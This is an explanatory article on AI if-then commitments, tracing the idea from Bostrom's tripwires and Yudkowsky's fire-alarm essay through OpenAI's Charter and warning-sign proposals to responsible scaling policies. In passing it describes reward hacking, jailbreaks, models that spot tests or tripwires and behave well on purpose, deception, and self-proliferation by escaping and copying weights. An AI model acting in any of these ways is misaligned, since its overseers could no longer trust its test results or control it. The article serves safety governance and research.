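# From AI tripwires and warning signs to if-then commitments

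## What an if-then commitment says

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about artificial intelligence (AI) that takes effect only if an AI model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Most of the promises so far come from the companies that build the most capable models, which publish them in documents with names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "frontier safety framework". These commitments focus on large, sudden dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do research without human direction.

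The standard wording comes from Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The commitment also includes a promise to delay the model's release or development if the mitigations would not be ready in time. Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help from it. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he describes.

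X and Y are blanks that a developer or regulator has to fill in. A usable commitment needs five parts: a condition (the capability that changes what the developer may do, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire), a test that shows how close a model is to that capability, the safeguards, the delay, and someone who checks the developer. The sentence contains only the condition, the safeguards and the delay. Karnofsky covers testing and checking later in the paper, but both are necessary. Without tests, nobody knows whether the "if" has come true, and outsiders can't tell whether the "then" has happened unless someone checks.

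METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had divided the subject in nearly the same way a year earlier. The headings in its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, which match the condition, the safeguards, the test, the delay and the checking. METR wrote for developers and phrased its headings as questions that a company should answer about itself. Karnofsky's version is more general, since a government could fill in the same blanks and enforce the result.

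Later definitions are often looser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review, defines if-then commitments as protocols that trigger particular responses once a model reaches a capability threshold fixed in advance. Its example responses are tighter security, controls on use and live monitoring, with no mention of delay. The company documents that the review compares also differ on delay. At its highest risk level, OpenAI halts further development until its safeguards meet a set standard, whereas the chip maker NVIDIA requires an independent committee to approve a detailed risk assessment at its highest level. Both rules are conditional, but only OpenAI's includes the delay that Karnofsky made part of the form.

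The "if" also varies: in Karnofsky's sentence the trigger is the capability itself, while in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) it is something like clear evidence of the capability. If a model has the capability but no test detects it, a developer bound by Karnofsky's sentence has unknowingly broken its commitment, while one bound by the evidence wording has not. Some developers have acted without clear evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

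### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about biology. If-then commitments focus on frontier models because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear in them first.

Training gives a model its abilities. A computer works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. The weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, which is why Karnofsky lists theft of the weights alongside misuse by customers as a reason for safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, so people can get a copy without stealing it.

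Deployment means putting a trained model to use. METR counts use inside the company as well as public release, since an employee can misuse a model too. Building a model and deploying it call for different safeguards. In METR's bioweapons example, the developer needs strong information security before it is safe to build the model, because a thief could take the weights as soon as they exist. It needs monitoring and restrictions on use before it deploys the model. A promise that covered only deployment would therefore allow a developer to keep a dangerous model in a poorly guarded data centre. In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer that cannot meet the safeguards should not even store the model.

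A model's abilities can keep growing after the main training run ends. Developers can refine it on particular tasks, give it software tools or find better ways of prompting it, and METR counts all of these as scaling. So a model that is already on sale may later meet the condition.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a dangerous task or some part of one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early work on such tests, uses "evaluation" for the whole process of measurement, including the test conditions, the grading and how the evaluator reports the result. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when skilled people try hard to bring the ability out, rather than what it will do for an ordinary customer. A model that declines every question about nerve agents may still know a great deal about them, and the condition in an if-then commitment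 concerns that knowledge.

People usually defeat the safeguards behind these refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a conversation so that the model breaks its own rules. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks could get models to cooperate with nearly any task. Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 attacks on safeguards succeeded less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. Developers look for jailbreaks themselves, and some pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February 2026. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological weapons requests at least as well as all the participants in its paid programme combined. It counted the goal as met in October, on its own assessment.

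### Why people who disagree about timing can agree on the promise

People who work on AI disagree widely about how soon models will become dangerous, and some doubt that they will. Open Philanthropy cites a 2023 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all tasks by 2048, but the same odds that it could automate all occupations only by 2120. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 72-year gap suggests that even experts' forecasts are inconsistent.

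People can agree to a conditional promise without first settling how close the danger is, which they would have to do before agreeing to stop now or to carry on freely. METR had in mind both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry and wanted to keep building to learn what the threats were. METR argued that if developers base decisions about further scaling on test results, they will halt where dangerous abilities appear and continue where the worry was overblown. According to Karnofsky, those who think the danger is close expect important safeguards soon, and those who think it remote expect little burden beyond the tests.

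A little algebra shows why this works. Let p be the chance that a model gains the capability within some period. Let D be the damage that the safeguards would then prevent, C the cost of the safeguards and of any delay, and T the cost of the tests. The commitment is worth making when

p × (D − C) > T.

The two camps put very different numbers on p, but p does not affect whether D is larger than C. If T is small, a person with a low p may still find the promise worthwhile. With D − C at 100 units and T at half a unit, someone who puts p at one in a hundred expects a net gain. The two camps do have to agree that the safeguards are worth their cost once the capability exists. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a sequel to the September paper, makes much the same comparison, counts the lost benefits of delayed AI among the costs, and calls the result a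 high bar.

This is a good argument, though it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it assumes that the tests work. METR made its own claim on the same condition, and worried both about tests that miss real danger and about tests that constantly raise false alarms. A false alarm imposes a burden even if the sceptics are right that the capability will never arrive.

Karnofsky chose if-then commitments for safeguards that are slow and difficult to build, so a company that starts work on them only when a test result comes in will be late. It has to guess in advance when models will reach the tripwire capability. He imagines a company that expects this in N years and staffs its security teams accordingly. Two developers could make the same commitment but spend very different sums this year because they disagree about N. If the capability comes earlier than expected, a developer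 has to delay the release.

Some people have rejected if-then commitments. In October 2023 METR revised its page after readers objected that it might lead people to treat company policies as a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide one. Karnofsky concedes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, because no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability. Others, at the opposite extreme, doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance. If-then commitments appeal most to people between these positions, who are unsure when the risks will arrive and are willing to decide based on evidence.

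If-then commitments are most useful for dangers where the first incident could itself be a catastrophe. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a poor fit, because banks would improve their detection after the first wave of AI-assisted scams and prevent much of the damage.

### The main steps, 2014–2026

The vocabulary is older than if-then commitments themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used "tripwire" for a mechanism that monitors a single AI system and shuts it down at signs of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would be no agreed signal for when to act. Company policies followed in 2023. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. That year, the European Union and California also turned parts of the practice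 into formal guidance and law.

The same if-then form was still in use at the end of 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide standards. As summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), these would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. On the same day, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the safety standards it required before training that model and wanted time to meet them; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

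| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom describes tripwires for a single AI system |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky argues that no agreed alarm will sound |
| September 2023 | METR, then ARC Evals, sets out responsible scaling policies |
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
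| March 2024 | The International Dialogues on AI Safety issue a statement in Beijing |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen developers promise safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit |
| September 2024 | Karnofsky publishes the standard sentence |
| December 2024 | Karnofsky publishes a list of candidate tripwires |
| 2025 | Several developers add safeguards because they cannot rule out dangerous capabilities |
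| 2025 | The European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| 2025 | California enacts SB 53, with transparency rules for safety frameworks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic sets dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November 2026 | Anthropic moves pre-training of its next model to January |
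| November 2026 | OpenAI proposes safeguards before each new capability threshold |

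## Tripwires and warning signs before the 2023 policies

People had been writing about alarms, warning signs and promises for dangerous AI since at least 2014, well before the first company policies came out in late 2023. Karnofsky nevertheless wrote a year after those policies that "there was little discussion" of such ideas before them. This section judges how close each earlier text came to an if-then commitment by asking what triggers the response, how the trigger is measured, what the response is, and whom it binds.

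### Alarms on a single system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. A tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if it detects signs of dangerous activity. The trigger is an event in one system, and the response is automatic. The definition places no obligation on the developers, who could restart the system afterward. Bostrom saw tripwires mainly as temporary protection during development and doubted that any human-designed tripwire would hold against a superintelligence.

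Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) applied the idea to reward hacking in ordinary machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system earns a numerical reward for doing well and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Reward hacking happens when the system finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes instead of cleaning if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

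Their trip wire is a weakness that the designers deliberately leave in place and monitor. The agent could exploit it, but would leave it alone if it had the right goal. If the agent does exploit it, the monitor alerts the designers and stops the agent at once. For the cleaning robot, the weakness might be a switch within easy reach that turns off its camera.

Amodei and colleagues put trip wires last in a list of ten possible defences against reward hacking. They wrote that trip wires don't solve the problem, but may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm in a less obvious way, so an untouched trip wire becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as agents become more capable.

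Engineers still use the word in this sense. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, gives the example of a tripwire that deactivates a system if it scores far higher than anyone expected, since the operators can then assume that it is tampering with its reward. The trip wires in *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training language models to follow instructions, do not shut the model down. They are instructions that tempt it to cheat, for example by copying out the placeholder for a blog title instead of writing one, and the researchers count how often it does so. They leave these instructions out of the reward calculation so that the model does not learn to get round them, which partly addresses the worry from 2016.

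*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) comes closer to a conditional commitment. It describes a test question with a deliberately wrong official answer. A model that gives this answer may have obtained the hidden answer key, so a "pass" triggers an investigation. The paper recommends specifying the response in advance and treating a pass as an alarm rather than proof, since coincidence or an unrelated bug could produce the same result. This small experiment has a condition, a test and an agreed response, but the rule applies only to the people running it.

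### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky asked whether any signal would get people to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He pointed out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of fire, weaker than smoke coming from under a door. It is useful because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He cited experiments in which students alone in a room responded to a fire 75 per cent of the time. He argued that people in company hesitate because they fear embarrassment more than wasted effort.

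Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AGI. Important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to some of the scientists closest to them, so experts' estimates of how far away a technology is are unreliable. He wanted people to start work without waiting for an alarm. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, quoted his warning that those who wait will act too late to help much "in the best case".

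A commenter on the website MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, having seemed ten years away for far longer than ten years. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky's argument relies on technologies that did arrive, such as the aeroplane, and those cases can't show how often a technology that seems remote really is remote. But the objection doesn't undermine his point about alarms, since people can hesitate when evidence is ambiguous, whether or not the danger is real.

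His essay helps explain what an if-then commitment might be good for, though it has no trigger and binds nobody. A threshold that developers agree on in advance makes it acceptable to act on imperfect evidence, as he thought a fire alarm did, even though the evidence is no better. The hard part is agreeing on the threshold. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers named the milestones that would considerably change their minds. The subject came up in 22 transcripts, and most of these researchers had some milestone in mind, but they did not all name the same one. Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions, and one participant would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Another was waiting for a system that made AI researchers ten times as productive, and two would watch for companies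 keeping their best models to themselves.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared a late race to build AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical triggering condition.

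The Charter has a trigger, a response and a party making the promise, so it is closer to Karnofsky's form than anything else from before 2023. But it gives no way to measure the trigger. An if-then commitment avoids disputes about timing, whereas OpenAI's sample trigger is a forecast about timing. One person at OpenAI might have put a rival's chance of success at 60 per cent and another at 10, and no test would have settled the disagreement. OpenAI would also have judged whether the rival was "value-aligned" enough to deserve its help.

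The trigger also depends on a rival's progress, while someone worried about dangerous models would want it to depend on OpenAI's models. Those models could become very dangerous without triggering the promise if no careful rival was ahead, and the promise did not apply to a race against a careless rival.

The Charter's later history shows how uncertain a voluntary promise can be. OpenAI completed a corporate restructuring in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had criticised the original plan, welcomed the requirement as an important concession in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group added that the promise to stop and assist would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

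OpenAI has since published new principles. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they leave out the offer to step aside. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named five core principles to guide its work, but that offer stayed in the Charter on the company's website. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal moved the trigger to the capability of the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes.

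### Canaries for the whole field

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed warning signs for AI that he called canaries, after the birds miners once took underground because the birds collapsed before the air became deadly to people. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises his list: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Etzioni argued that if these appeared, it would be time to start paying attention to the risks of AGI. A forum reply, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries appearing and AGI, and that otherwise people should worry much sooner.

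Etzioni had picked his canaries by judgement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, presented a method for choosing them in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) and extended it in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). In the second paper, they objected that surveys asking experts when AI would reach various milestones couldn't explain why the experts disagreed or what would change their minds. Other projects tracked progress on many measures without working out which ones mattered.

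In their method, researchers choose an event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and ask experts what stands in the way. Each expert answers from daily experience. For example, a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods, and a psychologist describes human capacities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they pick out the canaries, which are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that blocks the way to something important.

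For a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines about what held machine learning back from human-level performance. One chain in their diagram runs from handling abstract concepts to accounting for unobservable things, and from there to reasoning about causes. They arrived at three candidate canaries:

- representations that keep the separate features of an input apart, so that a system can recombine them;
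- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, recognise it and use it again;
- the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The two authors drew the diagram themselves, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of what a panel of experts would choose. The canaries also lack tests. No score defines when a system has "flexible memory", so two people could look at the same chatbot today and disagree about whether this canary had collapsed.

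The proposed response is also much milder than a pause, and nobody is obliged to act when AI reaches a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted forecasters to track progress towards each canary, and policymakers to prepare for its effects or regulate research in that area. They especially favoured public deliberation, in which citizens discuss a technology while there is still time to influence it.

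They recognised that progress after a canary might be too fast to leave time to respond, which was the forum's objection to Etzioni. They also saw that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the work that worried them. Because a missed warning seemed worse than some wasted monitoring, they favoured a low bar for calling something a canary. A low bar is sensible when a false alarm takes a little attention but harder to defend when it holds up a product, so developers who have promised delays have more reason to argue about where the bar should be.

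### Tests that could stop a training run

Whittlestone was also one of the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The others included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals. The paper connected warning signs to tests of particular models, and those tests to decisions about training and release.

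"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) considered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It listed nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building AI, awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation (escaping and running copies of itself). It suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own. Separate alignment evaluations would look at whether it had such aims. The if-then commitments that followed kept much the same focus on what a model could do.

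The early warning comes from weaker models. Before a large training run, the developer tests its previous models and smaller experimental ones, and tries to forecast how the new model will perform. It then repeats the tests at regular intervals during the run. These tests inform one developer about the model it is about to build, whereas a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense is a sign to everyone that the field is advancing.

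If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay the run or pause one already under way. It can then study how the problem arose, change the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. To make delays easier to bear, Shevlane and colleagues also advised developers to have other useful work ready for the idle computers and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates.

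At deployment, bad results may likewise be a reason to withhold the model or release it with tighter restrictions. Even with good results, the developer should widen access gradually, keep monitoring, and test again after any update that could increase the risk. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that some models might need testing before the company's own staff could use them, for example as coding assistants.

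Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals tested both for self-proliferation. But Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests could miss dangerous capabilities. Some capabilities appear only at larger scale, so tests of a weaker model may give no warning of them. Others go unnoticed at first. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. A model that detects that it is being tested might also behave well on purpose, just as an agent might detect a tripwire.

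The paper's trigger is still only a "sufficiently concerning" result. It doesn't specify, for example, a level of hacking skill at which a developer must stop. Its recommendations also bind nobody. It recommends that developers write internal policies and that governments require outside audits, and it suggests that an auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. The responsible scaling policies that followed turned some of this advice into commitments.

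### How "tripwire" changed its meaning

In 2024, Karnofsky used "tripwire" to mean an AI capability, such as being able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Unlike Bostrom's tripwire, which stops a machine, Karnofsky's creates a duty that people at the company that owns the machine have to carry out.

The change also separated the condition from the detector. A tripwire in the older sense is a monitor, and it is tripped only when it detects something. Karnofsky's tripwire is a condition that has to be detected by other means, so he also needed evaluations, and he suggested acting while a model still seemed some distance from the tripwire.

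Automatic shutdown had an advantage that was lost in the change to if-then commitments. It doesn't depend on the courage of managers who have a product to release, whereas a company that finds a dangerous capability has to decide to obey its own rule. But a shutdown mechanism protects against little except the system's own behaviour. It doesn't help if a thief copies the weights or a customer asks an obedient model for help making a weapon.

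### Judging the past by commitments nobody made

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 for "retroactive if-then commitments". He asked readers to imagine conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as that developers should pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. He said that models had since met or nearly met all the conditions he imagined, and that development had continued. He wanted companies to pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies had fully implemented them.

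Anyone who writes a list in 2025 knows what happened after 2020 and can easily choose conditions that came true. Among the real lists from around 2020, neither Etzioni's canaries nor those of Cremer and Whittlestone include deception. But Dickens's worry about deception predates 2020. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about agents that might see through a trip wire, so a careful person in 2020 could well have listed deception.

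The wording is a bigger problem. Amodei and colleagues also reported that agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. If that counts as behaviour that looks misaligned, the condition was met four years before the imaginary commitment. Someone drafting a real commitment in 2020 would have known this and written a narrower condition, and nobody can say whether later models would have met it.

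Dickens conceded that one model had fallen short of the required score, but thought it had come close enough to leave some doubt. He argued that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for caution, and a real commitment can allow for it by setting the trigger early. But it does not show that people failed to honour their own conditions, because a critic who chooses the margin afterwards can make almost any result count.

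The claim that nothing was done is also out of date. Several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the autumn of 2026, although none of them did so in response to Dickens's list.

His argument is most useful as a question for people who now support if-then commitments. Would they have accepted his condition in 2020, and if so, what have they learned since that justifies carrying on? They may have a good answer, such as that the deception seen so far has appeared mainly in tests and done little damage, or they may just have got used to it. Only a dated list of warning signs can help to show which is true. The milestones that researchers named in the interviews published in 2026 could serve as one in a few years, though there is no agreed response to them.

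### Was there little discussion before late 2023?

Karnofsky's statement is too strong if it refers to the parts of an if-then commitment. By May 2023 people had proposed alarms that stop a system, a method for choosing warning signs, a public promise with an example of what would trigger it, and tests that could halt training. In February 2023 researchers had also discussed the evaluation paper's subject online and held a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Staff from all three companies that later published the first detailed frameworks helped write the paper, so the ideas had reached some of the people best placed to use them.

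Karnofsky is nearly right about the complete form. None of these texts combines a named capability, a test for it, required safeguards and a developer's promise to wait. OpenAI's Charter makes such a promise but includes no test. Shevlane and colleagues describe tests, but no developer promises to wait. The last row of the table gives Karnofsky's version for comparison.

| Text | Trigger | How anyone measures it | Response | Who is bound |
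|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Signs of dangerous activity in one system | Diagnostic tests, possibly without the system's knowledge | Automatic shutdown | Nobody; the mechanism acts on the system |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | An agent exploits a planted weakness | Monitoring of the weakness | Alert the designers and stop the agent | Nobody; the designers choose to set the trap |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | None; he expects no agreed signal | Not applicable | Start work without waiting | Nobody |
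| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI | No test; a forecast such as better-than-even odds within two years | Stop competing and assist the rival | OpenAI, by its own promise |
| Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020–21 | Progress on a milestone that unlocks many others | Expert judgement and a causal diagram; no fixed test | Monitoring, public deliberation, possible regulation | Nobody |
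| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Worrying results for dangerous capabilities or alignment | Tests on weaker models, during training and around release | Delay or pause training; withhold or restrict the model | Nobody yet; advice to developers and governments |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | A named tripwire capability | Capability evaluations, with a safety buffer | Named safeguards, with delay if they are not ready | The developer, by promise or by regulation |

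## From responsible scaling policies to if-then commitments

Four months after Shevlane and colleagues published their advice, Anthropic made a promise of that kind about its own models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023. METR followed on 26 September with a general account of what such a policy should contain. METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea, and it pointed to statements by Anthropic, a Californian state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary.

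Over the next twelve months, the British government, a group of mostly academic researchers, sixteen companies and Karnofsky each restated the idea in different words. Some of the changes in wording affected what a developer would have to do.

### METR's five questions

METR defined a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those measures improve.

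This definition specifies how far a developer may go with given safeguards, while Karnofsky's later sentence specifies which safeguards a given capability requires. The two are logically equivalent, because "if a model has X, then Y is in place" and "without Y, no model with X" both rule out only a model with X and without Y. A developer can comply by finishing the safeguards or by holding back the model. The texts of 2023 and 2024 differ considerably in which of these they stress.

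METR turned its five headings into questions for the developer:

- **Limits:** which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be?
- **Protections:** which parts of the current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks?
- **Evaluation:** how will the developer promptly catch early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit?
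- **Response:** if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot catch up quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution?
- **Accountability:** how will the developer keep its promises, let others verify them and criticise the policy, and avoid rushed or opaque changes to it?

A limit in this sense is something the developer observes, such as a test result. METR's question also allows for uncertainty, since an observation that strongly suggests danger is enough.

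Besides bioweapons, METR discussed self-proliferation, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Someone could use a system with this ability to make a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software flaws. METR thought the worm might grow to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down. The main safeguard is information security strong enough to stop anyone, potentially including the model itself, from taking the weights. METR also considered society's defences. If other AI systems could one day find and stop a replicating model, a developer might need less protection for a model with the same capabilities.

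METR knew of no adequate safeguards for some capabilities, such as the ability to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so bring such a danger sooner. Protecting against these might require major advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a policy could commit the developer to pause indefinitely until those advances came. Such an if-then commitment has a condition but lists no measures to complete, so the pause is the only protection it provides.

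METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It wanted rules requiring developers to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and restrict those systems when nothing else will contain the risk. Industry standards, outside audits and national laws could all include such rules, and METR also mentioned treaties and conditional sanctions. But someone had to work out which tests to run, how often to run them, and which safeguards each capability calls for. Companies can revise a policy faster than a parliament can revise a law, so METR saw responsible scaling policies as practice for regulation.

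METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned by following them. Eventually, regulators could draw on tested practices and hire people who had implemented them. METR did not want the law simply to copy company policies, because it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

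The first part of this forecast came roughly true, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic with policies of their own within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that all include tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. On accountability, though, the companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Karnofsky also noted that Google DeepMind's framework left the company to choose case by case which safeguards went with which capability. These gaps make "reasonably strong" a generous description of the first set of policies.

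### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* is built around AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels. Biosafety levels require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Similarly, each higher ASL sets stricter safety, security and operating requirements for AI models.

According to Plushcap, a website that condenses company blog posts, ASL-1 models pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 models substantially increase catastrophic risk. Models at ASL-4 and above would have qualitatively greater potential for catastrophic misuse.

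Karnofsky quotes both halves of Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment. The condition is that a model substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe by spreading dangerous abilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic planned to start by testing for bioweapons risks. If a model meets the condition, security must be strong enough that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights and theft is expensive even for a state. Anthropic also required strong measures against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to a jailbreak. Karnofsky found the condition similar in spirit to his own example, but less specific.

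Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. It warned that following them might require research breakthroughs. For example, a higher level might require positive evidence that a model is safe, which Anthropic said in 2023 was generally impossible to provide. A pause at that point could last until someone solved the scientific problem, regardless of how much Anthropic was willing to spend.

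The policy also covered METR's other two headings. Anthropic would test its models at regular intervals and design the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of capability it was worried about. It would share the results promptly with its board. As part of reaching ASL-3, it would set up a way for staff to report non-compliance anonymously. At ASL-4, it wanted external audits to support its measures.

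The comparison with biosafety makes AI safety look a little more mature than it is. Biologists classify organisms they can study, and the precautions for each level are well established. Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not yet exist, and it promised to define further levels later. It acknowledged this difference when it announced the policy, contrasting the "relatively stable" biosafety system with its own, which it expected to revise rapidly.

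The word "level" was also somewhat ambiguous in the 2023 policy. It referred to both a capability threshold and the precautions that went with it, so "an ASL-3 model" might mean a dangerous model or a well-protected one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, uses "ASL Standards" for sets of measures. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, describes separate "Capability Thresholds" in the revised version that trigger upgrades to the safeguards, so the "if" and the "then" have different names.

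The promise seems to have had some effect inside the company. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. That is the company's own account, but it describes the early preparation that a conditional promise is meant to encourage. The levels later lost prominence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.1* (2026) covers them in a page of notes in an appendix, while its main sections deal with recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance.

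### The British government's version

Before the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government encouraged leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. To help readers judge these policies, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October. The guide lists nine processes, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Many leading companies had promised six of the others in July 2023. The government said that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination.

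Responsible capability scaling had seven parts. A developer would assess risks before building or releasing a model, set risk thresholds in advance, and commit to specific safeguards at each threshold. It would adapt the safeguards to the stage of development and prepare to pause if they were not in place. It would share its methods with governments and other companies, and set up internal accountability and outside verification.

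Much of this resembles METR's list, but the government was more precise in a few places. It wanted developers to tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. But it doubted that any fixed set of tests could detect every risk, and advised developers to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings too. Developers would inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment. They might also warn customers in advance that access to a model could end, which would make it easier to withdraw one.

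The government also treated deployment as a series of steps, from small-scale use inside the company to a public release and finally to anything irreversible, such as publishing the weights. It advised companies to take small or reversible steps first, while they could still notice harm and stop it.

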